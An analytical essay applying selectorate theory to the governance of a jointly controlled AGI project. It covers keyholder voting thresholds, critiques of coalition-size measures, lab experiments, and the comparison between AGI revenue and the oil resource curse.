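The commander has to spend the most when a bare majority can replace her. If the threshold is three, she needs only three supporters to hold office. If it is seven, she also needs three, but they cost her less than half as much, because a challenger who must please seven people can offer each of them less. If removal requires all nine, she needs only one supporter and can pay that person little. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suspect that such supermajority rules are rare because members of the selectorate can see that they would lose their leverage.

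### Thresholds for use and thresholds for removal

Proposals for shared control of AGI tend to favour high thresholds, which make sense for decisions to use the system. When people can't reach a supermajority, whatever was already happening continues, so if six of nine keyholders must approve a use, any four can keep the system idle. But if removing the commander also takes six votes, she needs only four supporters to stay in her job. She would then spend about 2% of the budget on her supporters, half of what she would spend if five keyholders could replace her.

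A charter can therefore set the two numbers separately, for example by requiring seven of nine keyholders to approve a dangerous use and five of nine to replace the commander. Easy removal could let a bare majority install its own candidate and take over the project. The higher threshold for use reduces that danger, because the new commander would still need two keyholders from outside the majority to approve a dangerous use. This works only if she has to keep getting the keyholders' consent. If they unlock the system once and she can then run it as she likes, the approval rule no longer constrains her, however many keyholders had to agree.

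The wording of the removal rule can matter as much as the number of supporters it specifies. Blocking is possible because the challenger must gather W supporters of his own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare this to a constructive vote of no confidence, in which a parliament can dismiss a government only by agreeing on the next one. In an appendix, they drop this requirement, so the leader falls whenever fewer than W of her supporters stand by her. The blocking equilibrium then disappears, and the leader may instead recruit more supporters than she needs so that one desertion cannot bring her down.

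Applying their appendix condition to nine keyholders gives very different results from those in the table. If the commander needs the continuing support of five, her cheapest option is to pay six, which takes about 20% of the budget. If she needs seven, she must spend about 80%. If she needs all nine, she cannot stay in office, because a challenger can offer everything to a single keyholder while she has to satisfy the whole council. A commander is therefore more constrained when she needs many keyholders to stay in office, but safer when a challenger needs many to replace her.

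Requiring continued support has its own risk. In that version of the model, the challenger takes over once enough of the leader's supporters have left, even if only one or two people back him. A real charter would need a separate rule for choosing the successor, and would have to say who, if anyone, could use the AGI while the post was empty. If keyholders could easily dismiss a commander but couldn't agree on the next one, the system might sit idle for months.

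Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, gives a reason why a leader might accept a rule that makes her easier to remove. In his model, a leader needs captains to fight for her against rivals who arrive at unpredictable times, and she can pay them only after she wins. Once in power, she is tempted to cheat some of them. If each captain deals with her alone, a cheated captain withdraws his support, but the others never hear of it. Anticipating this, the captains trust her only if her force is small enough that she would want to keep every one of them. Myerson proves that such a leader would always be better off if she could commit to a larger force.

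A leader can make her promises to her captains believable by gathering them into a court, where they learn how she treats each of them. If she cheats one, all of them stop trusting her, and the next challenger defeats her. This threat gives her a reason to keep her promises, so she can recruit more people. In the 2002 game, the incumbent's promises are credible from the start, and being hard to remove only helps her.

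Myerson's argument applies most directly to the founding of an AGI project, when a would-be commander still needs governments or companies to contribute chips, money and staff. They have little reason to believe her promises if she will be almost impossible to dismiss once the system works. A court also depends on its members being able to share information with one another. Keyholders who hear about one another only through the commander are like Myerson's isolated captains, even if the charter allows five of them to remove her.

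## How well coalition size predicts what governments do

No government publishes the number of supporters its leader needs, so researchers testing selectorate theory have to infer W from a country's institutions. For *The Logic of Political Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues relied mainly on Polity, a dataset that scores political institutions, and on data collected by the political scientist Arthur Banks. *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid* (Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug, 2016) describes the procedure. A country gets one point if its regime is not military, one if its chief executive neither inherited the post nor won it in a rigged, unopposed election, one if recruitment to the post is open, and one if it has a competitive party system. W is the total divided by four, so it has five possible values from 0 to 1. The measure of S depends on how the country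 selects its legislature and has only three possible values.

This index does not count the members of a coalition, so a junta of five officers would get the same score as a junta of fifty if their other institutions matched. The book describes its measures as "crude and primitive" but good enough to show whether politics broadly follows the theory.

Some of the scores are impossible under the theory's own definitions. The winning coalition (W) is always part of the selectorate (S), so W can't be larger than S. Bormann and colleagues found that it was larger in 1,513 of 12,459 observations, each covering one country in one year. W/S is also undefined when S is zero, so the book uses an adjusted formula. Even with that adjustment, the ratio is above one in about 2,000 observations, which would give a defector a more than 100% chance of a place in the next coalition.

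The loyalty norm depends on W/S, the ratio of coalition size to selectorate size, but researchers can hardly test it with these data. Clarke and Stone point out that W and W/S correlate at 0.99, so regressions on either give practically the same answer. Measures this closely correlated cannot show whether, as the theory predicts, five supporters drawn from a thousand will settle for much less than five drawn from nine.

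### What the 2003 book claimed

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues used these measures to explain economic outcomes such as taxation, government spending, saving, investment, growth and theft by rulers. They also used them to explain the provision of public goods, which they divided into "core" goods (civil liberties, political rights, transparency and peace) and general ones such as health, education and social security. For private goods, they used black markets, construction and corruption as indicators.

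In the reported results, the largest coalitions were associated with nearly 13.5 more years of life expectancy than the smallest, and with an illiteracy rate 20% to 40% lower. Coalition size was also said to explain these outcomes more consistently than other characteristics of democracy did. The second claim is bolder because most political scientists already expect democracies to have better schools than dictatorships. If the number of essential supporters is the reason, the theory has found the mechanism behind many of democracy's benefits, and explanations based on culture or civic attitudes would matter much less.

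Supporting this claim requires separating the effect of W from the effect of democracy, which is difficult because W is built largely from parts of a democracy score and the two correlate at about 0.8.

### Coalition size or democracy?

The usual way to separate two related causes is to put both into one regression. The estimate for W then comes from comparing countries with different coalition sizes but the same democracy score. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead used residualization. They predicted each country's democracy score from W and S, then replaced the score with the residual, the part the prediction missed.

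Clarke and Stone showed that this procedure does not control for democracy at all. A simplified version of their proof needs only two equations. Let D be the democracy score, and suppose that

spending = a + bW + cD, and D = g + hW + r,

where r is the residual. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

spending = (a + cg) + (b + ch)W + cr.

With r in the regression instead of D, the estimated effect of W is b + ch rather than the correct value, b. The extra term, ch, is the effect of democracy multiplied by how much democracy rises with W, so the estimate attributes to W all of the effect that W and democracy share. Leaving democracy out of the regression altogether would give the same estimate.

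The book treated income in the same way, so its estimates of W's effects also include the effects of wealth. Clarke and Stone work through the two sources of error using national savings as an example. In the table's first row, we apply the slopes from that example to government spending and get a result very close to the book's estimate.

| Outcome | Corrected effect of W | Added by democracy | Added by income | Effect of W in the book |
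|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending | −4.47 | about 2.9 | about 3.9 | 2.32 |
| Savings | −2.58 | −7.82 | 23.04 | 12.64 |

In the book, moving from the smallest coalition to the largest raised government spending by 2.32 percentage points of GDP. When Clarke and Stone included democracy and income directly, the same move lowered spending by a statistically significant 4.47 points. The corrected estimate for savings was also negative, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In both cases, income accounted for more of the change in the estimate than democracy.

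Clarke and Stone repeated the exercise for the book's two central empirical chapters. Of the 70 estimates they checked, 28 lost statistical significance and another five became significant in the opposite direction. Residualization had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. The estimate for life expectancy was more than four times too large, so the corrected effect is less than three and a half years instead of 13.5. The estimates for illiteracy were about three times too large.

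The errors most undermined the results considered most important, including those for economic growth, government spending and the core public goods. These outcomes are closely related to democracy, so W's estimated effect on them had the most room to shrink when the errors were corrected. In a few cases, such as trade, investment and measles immunisation, the faulty method had understated the support for the theory.

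In correspondence with Clarke and Stone, Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors defended residualization by arguing that democracy results from W. If so, b + ch measures the whole effect of coalition size, including any effect that operates through democracy. Clarke and Stone reply that even then the right method is an ordinary regression containing both W and democracy, provided that the unexplained part of democracy is unrelated to the unexplained part of the policy outcome. If the two are related, they argue, using the residual does not remove the problem. The book had claimed that W matters after controlling for democracy, and b + ch cannot support that claim.

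The corrected estimates compare countries with the same income and the same democracy score, so the figure of −4.47 does not show that a government would cut its budget if it had to please more people. If large coalitions help to make countries rich, holding income constant removes part of their real effect. Clarke and Stone checked that W and democracy were not too closely related for a regression to separate them, but the comparison still relies on the minority of countries in which the two diverge.

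### The authors' reply

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the criticism of residualization in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), published in the same issue. They ran new tests that instead controlled for the elements of democracy that are not part of W, the measure of coalition size. W had a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than those other elements did.

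These results are compatible with Clarke and Stone's because the two teams asked different questions. Clarke and Stone controlled for the whole democracy score, which shares several components with W, and tested whether W adds anything to it. Morrow and colleagues removed the shared components from the control variable but kept them in W, so they tested whether W's components predict policy better than the rest of democracy does. W could add little to the full score even if its components mostly predict policy better than the rest of democracy does.

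The second answer is useful for forecasting what a government will do, but less useful for explaining why. Competitive elections are a component of W. They might improve public services because leaders need many supporters, as the theory holds, or because opposition parties expose failures, or because voters can dismiss incompetent ministers. All three mechanisms would produce a strong association between W and good services, but only the first involves the number of people a leader has to reward.

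Gallagher and Hanson remained sceptical after the reply because the underlying measures had not changed. They cited separate work by Hanson on ethnically diverse countries, which found only weak and inconsistent evidence that W affects public goods beyond what ordinary measures of political rights and competition capture. Clarke and Stone had also replaced the book's measure with one from the political scientist Bingham Powell, which they thought closer to the theory. With that measure, ten results significantly contradicted the theory, 17 were insignificant, and only two, for income and openness to trade, supported it.

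### Newer measures of coalition size

*A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) replaces the five-point index of W with one built from V-Dem, a project that surveys experts on the politics of nearly every country since 1789. The new index averages four features: the independence of the body that runs elections, the independence of opposition parties, the barriers to forming a party or taking part in party politics, and whether power passes by heredity or within an army or a single party. It takes thousands of distinct values, so it can show much smaller differences between countries.

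Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared this measure with eight standard indicators of regime type, using each to account for 30 measures of government policy. The new W generally fitted the data better, including when they looked only at democracies or only at non-democracies. The result for non-democracies is the most relevant to small coalitions, because a measure that only separated democracies from dictatorships would be of little use within either group. However, a better fit does not prove that coalition size causes the policies, and the measure is still built from features of elections and parties.

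Melnick and colleagues' study of leaders' time in office estimates how strongly the new measure, W, predicts policy. Its regressions compare each country with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as geography or colonial history. When W rises from 0.4 to 0.8, roughly from the 25th to the 70th percentile of the data, equality of access to public services rises by about 0.4 standard deviations, the private share of rewards falls by about 0.25 standard deviations, and freedom of assembly rises by 1.2 standard deviations.

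The effect is thus largest for the outcome that most resembles the measure of W. A government that lets opposition parties organise freely will usually let people assemble, whatever the size of the leader's coalition, and V-Dem's experts rate both. The smaller estimates for public services and corruption are better evidence for the theory, because those outcomes overlap less with the measure of W.

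The outcomes are hard to measure as well. An education budget might pay for good schools or for contracts with the president's relatives, so Melnick and colleagues prefer an expert rating of how equally governments provide services to different political groups. They acknowledge that a country can score well by giving everyone equally little. The World Bank's spending figures avoid that problem, but they are more often missing for countries with small coalitions, which are the most important cases for the theory to explain.

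Even a perfect measure of W would not show what causes what, because leaders can change the size of their coalitions. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, estimated each country's risk of a revolution and of a coup from the leader's health and experience, the economy and existing institutions, then looked at how W changed over the next few years. Leaders tended to widen the coalition when revolution was the greater risk and to narrow it when a coup was. The estimated risks predicted these changes at least as well as actual revolutions and coups did, as one would expect if leaders act before the threat arrives.

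This finding complicates comparisons between countries. A ruler who fears an uprising might legalise opposition parties and build clinics in the same year to prevent it. Clinics and a larger W would then appear together even if neither had caused the other.

Bormann and colleagues use data on ethnic groups instead of parties and elections. They define W as the share of the population that belongs to ethnic groups represented in the executive, and S as the share that belongs to groups free from political discrimination, so W can never exceed S. After using this measure to repeat earlier studies of foreign aid, they present it as a valid alternative. But it counts a minister's whole ethnic group as part of the coalition. A dictator who appointed one minister from every large group would have a very large W on this measure and a very small one on the V-Dem measure. Researchers who measure W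 in these different ways may therefore be testing rather different theories.

### Dictatorships that defy the prediction

The Polity and V-Dem measures of W are based largely on a country's rules for gaining and keeping power, so they are open to the objection in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* that in some autocracies such rules don't exist or don't matter. If a president can ignore the constitution, his written obligations to a party congress don't show whose support he needs. An observer could try to identify the real coalition from who gets promoted, paid or purged. But W is supposed to explain how rewards are distributed, so inferring W from those rewards would make the theory almost impossible to disprove.

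The article also argues that poor measurement undermines the book's claims about how long rulers survive. Ryan Kennedy's *Survival and Accountability* (2009) tests whether W and W/S predict leaders' time in office, and Bormann and colleagues cite it as a more general critique of the indicators.

Gallagher and Hanson's companion chapter adds cases where the coalition was clearly narrow but the predicted result did not follow. They read selectorate theory as implying that all Communist states should resemble North Korea, where a small elite represses the population and does little for its welfare. China and Vietnam have instead combined one-party rule with rapid growth and large reductions in poverty. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore also developed quickly while narrow elites dominated their politics. The chapter also cites a study by Almeida and Ferreira, which found that both the best and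 the worst economic performances occur in authoritarian states.

Gallagher and Hanson trace the failure to two simplifications. One is treating public goods as a single bundle, in which schools and roads come with free speech and freedom of assembly. In a later version of the model that allows for revolution, a ruler with a small coalition responds to unrest by cutting the whole bundle, because a free press helps rebels to organise. Real rulers can build roads and still censor the press. A group controlling AGI could similarly give everybody cheap medicines while restricting what they may ask the system about politics.

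The other simplification is that all members of the selectorate want the same things. Gallagher and Hanson argue that when members want different things, a coalition's composition matters at least as much as its size. For example, a small coalition of exporters may want good ports and literate workers, while a small coalition of landowners may want neither.

Defenders of the theory could explain why dictatorships vary so much by pointing out that the leader of a small coalition has a large discretionary fund and is free to spend it on development. That would not help anyone predict which dictatorships will do well, which is what people deciding how to control AGI would want to know. The average difference between democracies and dictatorships is of little use in choosing between a council of five and a council of nine, since both are tiny coalitions.

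### Tests in the laboratory

Laboratory groups are much closer in size to a council of keyholders, and the experimenter can set the coalition rule. In both of Bausch's experiments, leaders who needed more supporters relied more on public goods. Citizens in the 2014 experiment were also better off on average under democratic rules.

Bausch expected democratic groups to do better in that experiment's contest between groups, because their members could communicate and make the best use of each person's skills. He found some evidence that they organised more efficiently, but they did not win more conflicts. This is a small reason not to assume that a broader coalition will be better at everything.

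The second experiment, published online in 2015, comes closer to testing the loyalty norm because the same leader could face re-selection repeatedly. People who had supported a small-coalition leader received more private goods in later rounds than people who had not, but supporters of large-coalition leaders had no such advantage. Bausch concludes that small-coalition leaders, unlike large-coalition leaders, can hold a particular set of supporters together over time by singling them out for reward.

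Small-coalition leaders also increased their own earnings as the game went on, which Bausch takes as a sign that they narrowed their coalitions once they had consolidated power. Melnick and colleagues similarly found that real leaders provide less the longer they stay in office. The agreement is encouraging because the two studies have different weaknesses, artificial stakes in the laboratory and doubtful measures of coalition size in the country data.

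The experiments support the theory's account of incentives better than any regression on countries does. One limit on what we can learn from them about keyholders is the price of public goods. In the worked examples, a coalition spends half its budget on public goods only when its size, W, equals their price, p, so a group small enough to fit in a laboratory will shift clearly towards public goods only if those goods are cheap. The founders of an AGI project could not choose a suitable price as an experimenter can.

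The second is who counts as the public. The leaders in Bausch's experiments shared their winnings within a group whose members then decided whether to keep them in office, so a public good there benefited people with a say in choosing the leader. For AGI, the closest equivalent is a benefit that an executive provides to every eligible keyholder, including those outside her coalition. The experiments therefore bear on whether she would treat the whole council fairly. They included no one in the position of the billions of people who would have no say, and a leader who was generous to all nine keyholders might still do nothing for anyone else.

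### From countries to keyholders

Country data include people who have no say in government, but only those within the country. If a government provides clean water to all its citizens, researchers count this as a public good even though foreigners get none. This makes it difficult to test Arena and Nicoletti's argument that inclusive governments may favour club goods, because national statistics do not distinguish a benefit restricted to citizens from one that a government would offer to everybody. Cross-country results therefore cannot show whether an alliance of democracies would share AGI with anyone outside it.

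These datasets are also too coarse to show the effect of four extra keyholders. In them, a large coalition means mass elections with competing parties, and a small one means a junta, a royal family or a ruling party's inner circle. Using the gap between Denmark and North Korea to estimate that effect would require assuming that the relationship holds smoothly from millions of supporters down to a handful. The varied record of dictatorships gives little reason to expect that.

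Countries with a high W usually also have protections such as courts, newspapers and opposition parties, and many acquired them under pressure from people who could strike or revolt. The founders of an AGI project could write a larger W into a charter without those protections or that pressure. If coalition size works by itself, as the laboratory results suggest it can, the charter would still change the executive's incentives. If the benefits in the country data come mostly from the other protections, adding keyholders would raise W without bringing most of those benefits.

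A more basic difference is that every ruler in the data needed other people's labour. Stalin had few essential supporters, but he could not have governed without millions of workers and soldiers. Gallagher and Hanson note that in the 2003 model, people outside the selectorate can exert power only by working less, which deprives the ruler of revenue. So even the ruler of the worst-governed country in the data had some reason to keep people alive and productive. AGI that could do nearly all their work might remove that reason, and regressions on past governments cannot be used to estimate what a small coalition would do without it. The closest cases are states funded by oil or foreign aid, whose rulers can manage without most of their citizens' taxes but still need soldiers.

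## Rulers whose income does not depend on citizens' work

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* divides a leader's revenue into taxes, which rise when citizens produce more, and free resources, such as oil rents and foreign aid, which do not depend on citizens' work. Besides the rival who might win over a leader's supporters, the paper adds a revolutionary who might lead the rest of the population against her.

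If F stands for free resources, N for the number of residents and t for the tax rate, the leader's revenue is

R = F + tN·f(x),

where f(x) is what each resident produces when the government provides x units of public goods. Each further unit raises production by less than the one before.

### Why some rulers answer unrest with repression

Some public goods also help people to rebel. Citizens who can meet, publish and find out what their government is doing have an easier time organising against it. In the model, a revolt therefore succeeds with a probability q(x) that rises with x. Let G(x) be what a citizen would gain from a successful revolt, and k the cost of taking part. People stay at home as long as

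q(x)·G(x) ≤ k.

More public goods raise a rebellion's chance of success but reduce the gain, because people who already live well have less to win. Suppose that a citizen loses 10 by rebelling, whether or not the rebellion succeeds. In a country with hardly any public goods, the chance of success might be only 5% and the gain 100, for an expected gain of 5. In a country with excellent public goods, the chance might be 80% but the gain only 10, for an expected gain of 8. Both expected gains are below 10, so neither population rebels. In a country between these extremes, the chance might be 50% and the gain 60, for an expected gain of 30, so people rebel.

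A ruler in that middle position can prevent a revolt either by providing more public goods until people no longer want to rebel, or by cutting them until people are unable to. Cutting them shrinks the economy and therefore her tax revenue, but it also makes her supporters more dependent on private goods, so keeping them loyal costs her less.

A ruler who lives on taxes loses much of her income if she chooses repression, but a ruler with an oil field still has the oil. Oil also gives people more reason to rebel against a small coalition, because they get little of the money now and would get much more under a democracy. This makes buying them off more expensive and repression more attractive. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith could not prove this last step for every case, so they rely partly on simulations.

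In the main simulation of 10,000 residents, a ruler with fewer than 39 essential supporters faces no threat of revolt, because she provides too few public goods for rebels to organise. With between 39 and 494 supporters, she cuts public goods to stay safe, and with between 494 and 662, she expands them. Above 662, residents are already content enough not to revolt. A council of five or nine AGI keyholders would fall well inside the first range. As free resources grow, revolt also threatens rulers with smaller coalitions, who respond with deeper cuts.

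Free resources also give a ruler a stronger motive to shrink her coalition, since she can keep more of the money when she pays fewer people. Her supporters will normally resist a purge because any of them might be its victim, so she has to surprise them. Six days after becoming president of Iraq in July 1979, Saddam Hussein called the ruling party's leaders together and named 68 of those present as plotters, one by one. Guards led them out, those who remained cheered, and 22 of the accused were later executed.

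### Evidence from oil and aid

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the theory using data on 108 countries from 1972 to 1994. Their index of the freedoms that help people organise combines a civil liberties score, radios per person, the number of general strikes, and whether the government reports its tax revenue. To measure unrest, they compared the number of demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions with the number five years earlier. They estimated how oil exports and foreign aid, each as a share of GDP, predicted the freedom index five years later.

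Where unrest was growing and the coalition was as small as the measure allows, additional oil or aid worth 10% of GDP predicted a fall of about a fifth of a standard deviation in the freedom index. Where the coalition was largest, oil and aid had no significant effect. Both results fit the theory. They rely on the same five-point index of coalition size (W) that critics of the 2003 book attacked, but a standard democracy score gave similar estimates.

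The theory also implies that free resources should make no difference when unrest is falling. The estimates for aid fit this prediction, but the estimated effect of oil in small coalitions was at least as large as when unrest was growing. Oil therefore seems to go with fewer freedoms in autocracies whether or not the ruler faces a growing threat. The paper describes its measure of threat as primitive, so a better one might support the prediction, but the current evidence supports a general link between oil and repression better than it supports the paper's explanation.

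A second set of tests covered changes in coalition size in 134 countries between 1962 and 1999. When unrest was growing, additional oil exports worth 10% of GDP predicted a fall of about 0.02 in W, the index of coalition size, in countries with fairly small coalitions. This effect is slight, since one step on the index is 0.25. Aid was associated with democratisation when unrest was growing, but only in countries whose coalitions were already fairly broad.

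According to a footnote in the paper, the freedoms depend strongly on free resources, but measures of health do not. This supports Gallagher and Hanson's objection to treating all public goods as a single bundle.

### When machines earn the revenue

If AGI did nearly all the work, nearly all of a government's revenue would be free resources in the model's sense. Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment supplied just over 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024, and 46% in Britain. Much of that money would have to come from the owners of machines instead.

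The revenue equation gives a rough idea of how a selfish ruler would respond. Our own calculation uses f(x) = √x, from the paper's simulations. A ruler who faces no threat and wants only money chooses x to maximize T√x − px, where T = tN, which gives √x = T/(2p). She then spends half of what citizens pay in taxes on public goods, only because doing so raises her revenue. The table starts from a country whose citizens pay 1,000 in taxes, with p at 100 as before, and shows what happens as their work becomes less valuable.

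| Value of citizens' work | Taxes they pay | Public goods (x) | Spending on public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 5 | 500 |
| 50% | 250 | 1.25 | 125 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the value of citizens' work halves, the ruler cuts her investment in them by three quarters, because she loses revenue both from the lower value of their work and from her own cuts.

Her supporters would still want some public goods for their own use, but a small coalition wants very few. In the earlier worked example, a coalition of five with a budget of 1,000 bought only about 0.5 units for its own benefit, a tenth of what the tax motive alone justifies in the first row. The tax motive also accounts for most of what small coalitions provide in the paper's main simulation. A ruler with 39 supporters provides 233 units, and by the formula above she would provide 156 even with no supporters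 to please.

In the model's solution, free resources such as oil do not affect how much a ruler invests in citizens. A greedy ruler who discovers oil would still build a clinic if healthier workers paid enough extra tax. AGI reduces the value of the work itself, and therefore the extra tax from healthier workers, so in this respect the comparison with oil understates the problem.

### How citizens could lose their leverage

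Drago and Laine (2025) make the best-known version of the comparison in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that states and companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten those in power through votes or revolt. AGI would remove the economic reason. Like oil, it needs a lot of capital, and a few companies and governments would probably control it. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts stronger effects than oil has had, because AI does not run out and could also replace the workers and officials whom oil states still employ. It suggests watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in 2022 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil.

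Drago and Laine say that an oil state earns nothing from better schools. The calculation above suggests that this is too strong for oil, since educated citizens could still pay taxes, but it would be nearly true of a state whose income came from AGI.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loss that requires no selfish ruler. Companies and states adopt AI because those that don't will fall behind, and each step makes human participation slightly less necessary. For a while, the results might look good, with less crime, higher revenue and better public services. But governments extended education and political rights partly because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and willing officials, and that incentive would be gone. Paying everyone an income from AI profits would not restore it, because citizens would then depend on the state for their living,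 which would give the state more leverage over them.

This mechanism is harder to fit into selectorate theory. A leader who depends on a broad coalition has reason to serve many people, but she still has to compete with other states, and her voters may no longer understand decisions that AI systems have prepared. Adding keyholders would reduce the incentive to divert money to a small circle, but it would do much less to stop governments from gradually relying more on AI, which they are all under pressure to do.

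Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, focuses on how economic classes depend on each other. Feudal lords could not grow their own food, and factory owners needed healthy workers who could read. A rich family with robots might need neither workers nor markets. Carvalho describes a worst case, not a forecast, in which a family converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow the family's food and run its household. The family no longer sells anything, so the government has no transactions to tax. In this scenario, medical research might continue as a club good, available only within the elite.

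A more moderate paper, *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), looks at how AI concentrates capital. Training and running AI systems requires heavy investment, which gives technology companies a stronger interest in capturing their regulators. The paper concludes that the combined effects on workers and capital may strain democracy unless governments gradually adopt countermeasures. It also finds wide differences among current models in which jobs they classify as vulnerable, which is a reason for caution about any timetable.

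Elections could offset some of these pressures. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, notes that business benefited from a healthy, well-trained workforce in the twentieth century, and that full automation would set the owners of capital against everyone else. He still expects electoral competition to push politicians in advanced democracies to respond. Selectorate theory supports this expectation. In the earlier example, a leader with 5,000 supporters devoted 98% of her coalition spending to public goods without considering tax revenue. A large coalition can give a leader reason to provide public goods even when she doesn't need the taxes, so the danger is greatest where the coalition is small.

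### Does oil really make governments worse?

The comparison with oil is useful only if oil has the effects people attribute to it. Ross (2013) reviews the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable and increases some kinds of corruption. Petroleum is also associated with the outbreak of violent conflict in poorer countries under certain conditions.

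In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo object that most studies of whether oil hinders democracy compare different countries over fairly short periods. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and any of these might explain why it is not a democracy. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign that growing reliance on oil or minerals made countries less democratic.

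Andersen and Ross re-examined the same data in *The big oil change* (2014). They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, when foreign companies took most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments gained control of the money in the 1970s, and since about 1980 oil wealth has clearly hindered transitions to democracy, a change that is hidden by averaging over two centuries. Lall later filled gaps in the data statistically and also found a negative relationship between oil wealth and democracy, but only for the period after governments had nationalised their oil industries.

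Declining oil production provides further evidence. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose production had been falling for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and those of larger producers by about 20. Comparing each country before and after its peak removes many of the fixed differences between countries that worried Haber and Menaldo.

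Studies that measure oil as a share of the economy have a separate weakness, because conflict and bad government can themselves raise that share. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a short review of the debate, describes work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who argue that conflict and bad institutions make countries dependent on resources, rather than the reverse. A civil war that closes factories raises oil's share of GDP even if oil output does not grow. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith measured oil this way, so their estimates may partly reflect the damage that bad government does to other industries.

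On balance, the later studies make a fairly good case that oil has helped autocrats since governments took control of the profits. If private AGI companies kept their profits and moved them beyond the reach of tax collectors, governments would become poorer and no less dependent on their citizens. A project owned by governments, like the one Forethought proposes, would pay its members directly, so it would be more like a nationalised oil industry. AGI production also might not peak and decline as oil production does.

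### Norway, Botswana and Oman

Some countries with large resource incomes have served their people well. Norway has saved its oil money in a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. The economist Steinar Holden, quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*, points out that Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials, working courts and a critical press when it found oil. *The Intelligence Curse* also cites a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already highly democratic did not.

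Botswana shows that a country need not be rich before it finds resources to stay democratic and spend the income on its citizens. It was one of the poorest countries in the world at independence in 1966, and prospectors found its first large diamond deposit the following year. It has held competitive elections ever since and used diamond money to build schools, roads and clinics. Its rulers did face older limits, since chiefs traditionally discussed public business at open assemblies where men of the community could criticise them.

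Earlier institutions explain much less about the Gulf monarchies. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades. Both received a little over $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the oil money for itself, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand births in 2010.

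Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which led most Gulf rulers to buy support with welfare. In the model, a small-coalition ruler whose income does not depend on citizens' work should instead respond to that threat by cutting public goods. Gallagher and Hanson's objection applies here too, since a ruler can build hospitals without legalising political parties.

Strong institutions before the windfall help explain why Norway and Botswana stayed democratic, but Oman shows that even without such institutions, people can receive good public services if their ruler has reason to fear them. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would still secure good services after AGI. A ruler can later withdraw concessions, and AI surveillance and autonomous drones could make an uprising much less frightening.

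Norway is a more hopeful but incomplete example, because oil supplies about 30% of the state's revenue and the government still depends on its citizens' work for most of the rest. Nobody has seen how institutions like Norway's perform when that share is close to 100%. An AGI project with a new charter would also lack Norway's decades of practice in holding officials to account, even if all its founders were democracies. Timing may also matter for taxes. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a "token tax" on AI, urges governments to pass it before they lose their incentive to do so.

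### Would the owners still need customers?

One objection to these arguments is that companies need customers. If AI leaves most people without an income, its owners lose their customers, so they might support redistribution out of self-interest. Saint-Paul (2025) models this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*. In his economy, people buy basic goods first and add luxuries as they grow richer. Each good has one owner who can mass-produce it, and these owners, the "oligarchs", control policy. AI replaces all skilled workers, which reduces the owners' costs but eliminates the middle class that bought the luxuries.

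A tax on profits can help some owners and hurt others, as in this invented example. Suppose every worker now earns 100 from unskilled work, every good sells for 10, and mass production costs 5 per unit. A worker can buy the ten most basic goods, so whoever makes the twelfth sells nothing. Under Saint-Paul's equations, a tax of one third on profits, shared equally among workers, would raise their incomes to 120, enough to buy twelve goods. The maker of the twelfth good would then earn 3.33 per customer after tax. The maker of bread, who already had customers, would earn 3.33 per customer instead of 5.

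All the owners together would earn 40 per worker instead of 50. Redistribution helps luxury producers at the expense of those who sell necessities, and the owners as a group lose more than they gain. The outcome therefore depends on who holds power. A single dominant owner will choose a basic income just large enough for people to afford his product, if the state can collect the necessary tax. If it can't, he may prefer to restrict AI to preserve skilled jobs. If the owners compete by lobbying, those who sell necessities outbid the rest, and there is no redistribution.

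In Saint-Paul's model, workers also keep their unskilled jobs. AGI combined with capable robots would eliminate those jobs too, along with the wages workers spend on necessities. Sellers of necessities might then want some redistribution, but only if other people paid for most of it, because an owner who funds his customers' purchases entirely from his own profits is giving his product away.

Owners also do not have to sell to the public. In Carvalho's example, the family with the converted car factory has no customers, and Drago and Laine expect companies to trade land, energy and computing power with one another while states pursue territory and security. The argument about consumers is therefore strongest for keyholders whose wealth comes from mass markets. Unlike a council of generals, a council of retailers would need customers who can pay, but it would want them only rich enough to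 buy what its members sell.

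## Whether AGI reduces the number of supporters a ruler needs

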